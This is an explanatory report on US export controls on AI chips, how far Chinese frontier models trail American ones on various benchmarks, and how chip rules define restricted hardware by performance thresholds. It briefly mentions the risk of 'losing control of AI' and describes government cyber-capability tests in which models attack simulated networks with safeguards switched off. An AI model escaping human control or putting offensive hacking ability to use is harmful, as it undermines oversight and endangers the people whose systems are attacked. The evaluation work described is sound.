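# Export controls and the race in frontier AI: can the United States slow China and Europe?

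## What frontier AI is built from, and who builds it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at a given date. American companies build the strongest ones, and Chinese developers are some months behind. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run these models, and has also tightened its rules on the machines that make the chips. European companies can buy the chips, but Europe has few developers near the frontier. How much power Washington has over China or Europe depends on which inputs a model needs and who supplies them.

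### The inputs

Developers need computing power (compute), algorithms, data, skilled people, money and electricity. A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, thousands of chips run text, code and images through the model, compare its predictions with the actual data, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. Later stages reward good answers and completed tasks. The algorithms are the methods used throughout this process, including the model's internal structure, the training recipe and techniques for keeping the chips busy. Better methods reach the same capability with fewer operations, so researchers talk about effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A developer with half its rival's chips but methods twice as efficient has the same effective compute.

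The quoted price of a model usually covers only the final training run, which is a small part of the total cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training examples that a model writes), basic research and models that were never released. Skilled people matter most in this work because they have to decide which experiments to run on the available chips. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion for 2025.

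Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final training runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The comparison bears on how much a follower must spend to catch up. A company that can see which ideas worked for the leader can skip much of the search, so it should be able to put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't really. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies, with wide error bars on each. The mechanism is still plausible, but nobody has a good figure for how much it saves.

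Developers also need compute for inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. More inference compute lets a developer serve more users, and it can also improve the model's answers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* compares extra training to giving employees more years of schooling, and extra inference to giving them more time for each task. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its low effort setting, the model scored 35 on the firm's Intelligence Index at a cost of $0.98 per task. At the maximum setting, it scored 58 at a cost of $10.04 per task. A developer short of chips may therefore have to serve fewer people or give them a weaker version of the same model.

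Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). One chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. By late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

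Of these inputs, chips are the easiest for a foreign government to withhold. Ideas leak through publications, rumours and the behaviour of the models. China raises its own money and generates its own power. But a chip has to be manufactured, shipped and installed, and very few companies can manufacture a good one.

### From a chip design to a data centre

The supply chain for AI chips begins with design. Nvidia, in California, designs about half of all AI chips by number and over 66% by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's count of the five largest designers. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the others. These companies use specialised design software. MacroPolo, in an undated overview of the industry, names this software as one of the supply chain's chokepoints and the American firm Cadence as one of its main suppliers.

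Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC makes the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks later, in a step called packaging, it mounts the die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. HBM supplies data to the processor, which sits idle if there isn't enough HBM.

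High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has lately been the tightest constraint on AI chip supply. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), but only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. They could outbid phone makers for more wafers, but could get much more HBM only if manufacturers produced more. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the four companies' spending on components.

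TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch firm ASML. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and only ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). An EUV machine weighs 165 tons and, according to MacroPolo, costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
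| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | Huawei |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (Micron: United States) | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | JCET |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | No machine on the market |

China is trying to make everything in that table domestically. Huawei's Ascend chips, which are made in a separate manufacturing chain, accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, works without EUV machines because the Dutch government blocks their export to China. The industry names chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. MacroPolo placed SMIC at 7 nanometres, while Nvidia's next generation moves to 3. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank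 CSIS, says the Dutch block should "in principle" keep China from producing chips at 2 and 3 nanometres.

No single country controls the last step, building data centres. Anyone with the money, a site and a power connection can build one, and its customers can use the chips over the internet from anywhere. Lawyers call this remote access, and it has been awkward to regulate with rules written for physical shipments.

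### The developers

Five American companies matter most. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, with 58 points on 27 October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 50. By mid-September, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had both released models that outranked China's best, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

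That best Chinese model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. It ranked third in the world in July and ninth two months later, which suggests that a single ranking is a poor guide. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 in October and ranked first among all models on one test of agents working at a computer's command line. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model upset stock markets in January 2025. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that the company has since published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and by October it and V4.1 Flash both scored 32. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are best known abroad for open-weight models, whose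 trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

Europe's leading developer is Mistral, in Paris, which also publishes open-weight models. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round a European technology company has ever completed. Samsung led the round, and ASML and Nvidia took part, so three of Mistral's shareholders appear in the table above.

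### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can go to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list of controlled items and a second list, the Entity List, of foreign companies and people whose activities it considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. A seller whose product or customer falls under the rules must apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application case by case or starts from a presumption of denial.

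Most advanced chips never pass through an American port, so the controls depend on the foreign direct product rule for their reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* sets out two conditions for the version aimed at listed companies. An item, which can be an unfinished wafer, meets the first if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. It meets the second if the seller knows that a designated company on the Entity List will buy it, use it or take any part in the deal. If both conditions are met, the seller needs an American licence, even for a sale from Taipei to Shenzhen.

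The United States fabricates a fairly small share of the world's chips but supplies much of the know-how and design software, a position Corporate Compliance Insights describes BIS as using "to maximum effect". In 2020, BIS extended the rule to any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. Later versions cover advanced AI chips regardless of the buyer. American controls can block sales by foreign companies. South Korea's Samsung, for example, shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI, before a new round of controls effectively closed that market.

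The method has limits. To keep chipmaking machines out of China as well, Washington negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their controls with its own, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. The rules also lag behind the industry. BIS did not require a licence until November 2026 for chips bound for data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, notes that sellers can't avoid the new requirement by arguing that a foreign-made product has little American content, as they can under other parts of the regulations.

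### Why a lead, and what would count as success

People who want the United States to stay ahead give military, safety, political and commercial reasons. The military reason is that, under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", commercial advances in chips and AI also serve the armed forces. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that Chinese projects in the lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. He also argues on safety grounds that those projects would risk losing control of AI, which American companies are working to prevent, and that democracies can slow their own development only by as much as they are ahead. The political reason is implied by his framing of the race as one between democracies and the Chinese Communist Party. The commercial reason appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote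 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, which commits the government in a single sentence to both protecting American technology and promoting it worldwide.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's argument and finds it "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that nobody specifies which capabilities the United States would lead in, by how much, or for how long. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and a higher benchmark score supplies none of them. An overwhelming American lead might also prompt Beijing to move against Taiwan early, for fear of losing its chance. These objections weaken the military argument most, because many steps separate a higher benchmark score from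 a military advantage. They matter less to the point about slowing down, for which even a few months' lead would be useful.

Much of the dispute over export controls comes from confusing three aims: stopping a rival, delaying it, and limiting how widely it can use what it builds. Stopping China from ever reaching a given capability would require closing every route to it indefinitely, including China's own chips. Delaying China means only that it gets there later than it otherwise would. Limiting use means that China may well have the model but can't run many copies of it, so fewer people, companies and military units benefit, or they use it at a lower effort setting. Official language mixes these aims. The Congressional Research Service lists restricting access, slowing development and sustaining American leadership among the stated purposes, while Morrison Foerster describes an effort to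 limit the compute that Chinese companies need "to develop and deploy" frontier models.

If a Chinese developer matches an American model eight months late and can serve a tenth as many users, export controls have failed to stop China. Whether they have delayed it depends on how long the gap would have been without them. They may have succeeded in limiting use, provided that a shortage of chips is why the developer can serve fewer users.

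The aims can also conflict. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics argue that controls push China to build its own supply chain, so a delay now would make a longer delay harder to achieve later. Others would rather sell the chips and keep Chinese firms dependent on American suppliers, giving up some delay in exchange for influence. Both positions are weakened because Beijing was already seeking self-reliance. Its 2014 national semiconductor policy, issued eight years before the broad chip controls, set the goal of a world-leading industry by 2030. Delay is also hard to separate from limits on use, because the same chips can serve customers or run experiments, and a developer with too few has to cut back on one to do more of the other.

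## How far behind Chinese models are

In the spring of 2026, Stanford University's AI Index described the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). On 1 May, the US government's AI testing centre put the gap at about eight months. Both assessments can be right because the two bodies used different tests and units. Judging whether export controls have delayed China therefore requires deciding which kind of measurement is relevant.

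### Two ways to count the months

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level of capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking, since a historical comparison needs no assumptions about future chips, talent or research speed. If both sides improved at the same steady pace, the two lags would be equal. When the leader makes a sudden jump, the forward-looking lag grows at once, but the backward-looking lag doesn't change at first because the follower still matches the same old model.

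Companies release models every few weeks or months, so measured capability rises in steps, and even the backward-looking lag is imprecise. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), places Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. That gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The placement is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. One day earlier, China's best model on that index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the same method applied to Epoch AI's scores gives a lag of 7.1 to 7.9 months, so the measured lag fell by almost three months in a day. Fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' best models avoids these jumps, and gave scaling01 a lag of 6.1 months, but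 it also hides any real change of pace.

American companies also use models internally before anyone outside can test them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched it on 7 April under a programme named Project Glasswing, and released Claude Fable 5, which has about the same estimated capability, on 9 June. The time Chinese companies take to match that capability could be counted from any of these dates, and the first and last are three and a half months apart. scaling01 suspects that American companies also test for safety more thoroughly before release, which could make their lead another month longer than it appears.

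To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the Chinese trends until they reached Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161. Moonshot would reach that score on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December, nearly nine months after Mythos Preview's launch in April, with an uncertainty range of about 7 to 12 months for both forecasts. The trend for Chinese models as a whole reaches it on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Counting from Kimi K3's appearance in July instead would shorten the wait to between five and eight months for the same dates, so a forward-looking lag is hard to interpret without its starting point.

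### Putting many tests on one scale

The testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also houses the bureau that writes the export controls. To compare models across many tests, CAISI (2026) borrowed item response theory from the people who design school exams. Models play the part of students, and tasks play the part of exam questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

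σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model's odds of success on a task, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The ratio between two models' odds on the same task doesn't depend on the task's difficulty, so it is the same for every task, and a single number can describe the gap between the models.

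CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models on 16 benchmarks and rescaled the result so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released one day later in April 2026, scored 800. The 460-point difference is 2.3 triplings, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times DeepSeek's (3^2.3 ≈ 12.5). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and DeepSeek's are 1 to 12.5, which is a success rate of about 7%.

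The same arithmetic explains why easy tests make rivals look alike. The formula predicts that DeepSeek will succeed 42% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, and 89% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time. The capability gap is the same in all three cases, but an evaluator who used only tasks like the last one would report a difference of ten percentage points and might reasonably conclude that the race is close.

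### Eight months, and the case against it

CAISI estimated the gap in months by fitting trend lines to the scores of the best American and Chinese models it had tested. The lines were about eight months apart, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own technical report suggested a smaller gap. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old.

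| Benchmark in CAISI's evaluation | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 90% | 6 |
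| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Three benchmarks account for nearly all of the gap. Two are the ones CAISI describes as held out, meaning developers could not have trained on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. The third is CAISI's own selection of hacking problems. DeepSeek is close behind or level on the rest.

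Epoch AI, a private research group, used a different formula and a different set of benchmarks from CAISI's and matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to the same American model, GPT-5. Epoch's data give DeepSeek's model 149.2 points and GPT-5 150.0. This is the best evidence against the suspicion that CAISI, a government agency with an interest in the answer, picked tests that would produce it. The suspicion is reasonable, since NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published with CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, opened with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declaring that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the V4 results, and it also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

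CAISI may also not have got the best performance out of DeepSeek's model. An AI agent's score depends on the software around it, the number of attempts and the limit on how much text it may read and write. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, gave all models comparable limits, and reproduced DeepSeek's own published result on GPQA-Diamond. Reproducing that result rules out a faulty installation, but it is weaker evidence about the agent tasks, where the gap is widest and a set-up tuned to DeepSeek's model might have raised its score.

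The formula assumes that capability is one quantity, but the table suggests otherwise, since DeepSeek matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics contests and is far behind it at hacking. CAISI defends the formula by saying that the simple version predicts results well and gives each of its five domains equal weight. But equal weighting is still a choice, and a chemist and a military planner would weight the domains differently and get different lags.

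The hardest objection to answer is that the eight-month estimate uses one developer, DeepSeek, to represent all of China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored 151.0 on Epoch AI's index, nearly two points higher. American models had passed that level between five and six and a half months earlier. The two Chinese models' error ranges overlap, so Kimi may not be better. Still, the eight-month estimate is more reliable for DeepSeek in April than for China as a whole.

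### Other measurements, other answers

The Epoch AI index gives the longest consistent record. In its data, which run to December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The index uses a fuller version of item response theory than CAISI does. It gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. The slope describes how sharply scores rise with capability, so benchmarks that separate models poorly count for less.

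Epoch AI has a separate figure for open-weight models, a category that Chinese developers largely lead. Between January and May 2026, the best of them were on average four months and eight points behind the closed frontier. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points would normally take almost seven months. The two figures differ because the frontier had climbed unusually fast in the months just before. Open-weight models were level with closed models from four months earlier, but at the usual pace they needed nearly seven months to reach the current ones. Both figures are correct, but the four-month figure makes the race look closer.

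Tests of hacking ability show the same split more starkly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute ran open-weight models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into from end to end. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The institute estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them.

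That study compared the Chinese models with American ones from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. A joint British and American test in July measured the gap after those jumps. It used ExploitBench, which consists of 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 76.2% on average for the leading American models, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. Within weeks, then, GLM-5.2 was four months behind by one British measure and had less than a third of the leaders' score by another.

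Kimi K3 compares worse with the leading American models in the detailed results than in the averages. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the leading American models achieved full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leaders. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it has the ability but is unreliable. UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. They switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, the simulated network had no defenders, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

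Hacking tests are also becoming a worse guide to general capability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the next model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A low cyber score for that model will partly reflect Moonshot's caution, so an evaluator who converts that score into months behind will overstate the lag.

Developers choose favourable domains in their own announcements too. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none tested hacking, biology, chemistry or very long documents. In Epoch AI's tests of difficult research-style mathematics, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Results also varied by domain in late 2025,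 when CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking half a point behind GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test and slightly ahead on one mathematics contest. On one set of hacking tasks, it solved 40% against GPT-5's 73.5%.

### What a gap of 3% means

The smallest estimates of the gap are given as percentages. Stanford put the American lead on public rankings at 2.7% in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes a running estimate of the gap. It averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reported that the estimate fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

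Percentage gaps between models' scores can be misleading because most of these scales have an arbitrary zero. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, 3.2% below the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. American developers took about five months to cover a gap of that size. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2 on the same index, only 22% below Fable 5, though the difference between them in use is much larger than that percentage suggests.

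Percentages also have all the weaknesses of the tests behind them. Less than three weeks after China Daily reported the 3% figure, Artificial Analysis moved most of its Intelligence Index to private or held-out tasks. On the new version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored little more than half as high as the leader. An accurate percentage from one public ranking can be nearly useless for estimating how long a shortage of chips has held China back.

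### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

For past models, the forward-looking lag can be measured instead of forecast, by looking up when a Chinese model first reached the same score. The table does this with the scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026.

| American model | Release | First Chinese model with an equal or higher score | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18 |
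| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |

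Each score has a margin of error of two or three points, or about two months of progress at the current pace, so differences of a month or two between rows mean little. The GPT-4 row is especially uncertain. Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4 after 15 months, and Epoch AI's own maximum of 14 months comes from an earlier set of scores. GPT-4 was also hard for other American companies to match, and the first of their models to do so on this index, Claude 3 Opus, took nearly a year.

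The gap shrank most with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. China had been 15 to 18 months behind on GPT-4. OpenAI previewed its o1 series in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the preview versions four months later. R1 never matched the full version of o1, which had come out a month before it, and no Chinese model did until July 2025. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. He is right that the gap shrank, but he seems to overstate the earlier gap and understate the later one.

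Since then the catch-up time has ranged from five to nine months without an obvious trend. It was longest for o3 and shortest for GPT-5.3 Codex, which fits a modest narrowing in the first half of 2026. Even that narrowing is doubtful when the gap is measured in points. Qwen3-235B Thinking was 2.7 points below the best American model at its release in July 2025. A year later Kimi K3 was 5.2 points below, although it caused far more alarm in Washington and on the stock markets than its predecessor did. The frontier rose six points a year before reasoning models and now rises more than twice as fast, so the same lag in months now covers a larger gap in capability.

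By summer 2026, more Chinese companies were close behind. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 on 2 August, less than a point below Kimi K3. DeepSeek updated V4 Pro on 13 August, and the new version scored six points higher than the April one. American models had also improved, and the updated V4 Pro was still six to eight months behind them.

### The autumn of 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This looked like the closest a Chinese developer had ever come to the leading model, until the index changed on 27 October and the gap widened from three points to twelve.

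The change of index doesn't prove that nine points of Kimi's score came from training for public tests, because Artificial Analysis did more than hide more of the tasks. It also dropped three tests, added two new ones and made others harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the command-line test with 67%, but on a new test of scientific research done in the same way, it got 34% against GPT-6 Astra's 63%. On a private set of hard physics problems, it got 45% against Astra's 72%. The new index therefore reveals weaknesses in science and perhaps some overfamiliarity with public tests. It is the better guide to the frontier because scores on it are further from the maximum and developers have had less chance to prepare for it.

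The gap between the leader and the best Chinese model then grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks, on an almost unchanged index. By early December, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. The entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a column asking why American models have pulled ahead again, notes that no Chinese model remained in the top ten. American models also lead on a harder test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covers fields such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. Alibaba and Moonshot both had notable releases that month, but no Chinese model beat Google's two best, which scored 10.9% and 10.1%.

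Some of this is due to release timing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released flagship models in November, and the lag can rise as abruptly as it can fall, by three months overnight. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is still short by one backward-looking measure. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says that the model reached the level of an unnamed American predecessor within 93 days on another Artificial Analysis index.

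Other evidence suggests a longer gap. EconoTimes also reports that American limits on computing power could delay Z.ai's next model from November into 2027 and stretch the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months and blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training on a stronger model's outputs. A nine-month lag would be about the same as China's lag behind o3.

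On this evidence, the lag shrank sharply until early 2025, then held at roughly five to nine months, and has probably been growing since October 2026. The recent growth is the least certain part, because it rests on six weeks of releases. It can soon be checked against the forecasts of when a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview. If one does so around the turn of the year, the lag's apparent growth in the autumn was mostly due to the timing of releases. If none has done so by March 2027, Chinese developers will have fallen behind their own earlier trend.

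## The American rules on selling AI chips

The United States has changed its rules on which AI chips can be sold to China several times since 2022. How much of China's lag the export controls can explain depends partly on which chips those rules kept out. The rules mostly define restricted chips by their performance, so a seller can work out from a data sheet whether a chip needs a licence. A designer can use the same calculation to build a chip that doesn't need one, as Nvidia did twice.

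### How a rule picks out a chip

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry for high-performance chips, 3A090, to its list of controlled items. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's use of advanced computing in weapons design, military planning and surveillance, and sets a presumption of denial for most applications to ship such chips there. At a public briefing on the rule later that month, BIS (2022) said the United States aimed to stop settling for "relative" advantages in technologies such as advanced chips and to seek "as large of a lead as possible".

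The entry set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. One was on processing speed, in a measure that BIS has called total processing performance (TPP) since 2023:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of two is there because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers already count both in the speeds they advertise, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training models in 2022, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Without the bit length, a manufacturer could change a chip's score just by quoting its speed in another number format.

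The speed limit was 4,800. The other limit, on a chip's links to other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Training spreads a large model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave processors idle. BIS fairly clearly had the A100 in mind, since that chip was 4% above the speed limit and exactly at the link limit.

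Nvidia responded with the H800, which has the same TPP as the A100's successor, the H100 (989.5 × 16 = 15,832), but exchanges data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. American rules therefore restricted the A100 but allowed a chip with about three times its TPP. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, the model R1 is built on.

BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link test. Under the new rule, described in Akin Gump's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls on Advanced Semiconductors*, any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. So does a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor dies in square millimetres. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's alert, BIS added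 the density threshold to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. For example, a chip of 300 square millimetres with a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 6, so it needs a licence even though its TPP is far below 4,800. Three of these chips together would outperform an A100.

BIS also created a lower band for chips that it considered "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as Export Compliance Daily quotes it. A data-centre chip falls into this band if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is between 3.2 and 5.92. Sellers could ship some of these chips without a licence if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

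The table applies both rules to four Nvidia chips, of which only the A100 existed in October 2022.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Restricted under October 2022 rule | Restricted under October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

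Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 below the limit of 2,400. It also had to stay below a density of 3.2, so Nvidia built it on the same large, expensive 814-square-millimetre die as the H100 and disabled most of the arithmetic capacity. On any die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same performance would have put the chip in the lower band.

The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100, with only 15% of its TPP, but it reads memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for serving users. Training depends much more on arithmetic. A control based on TPP alone can therefore delay the training of new models while doing little to limit how widely Chinese companies use the ones they have.

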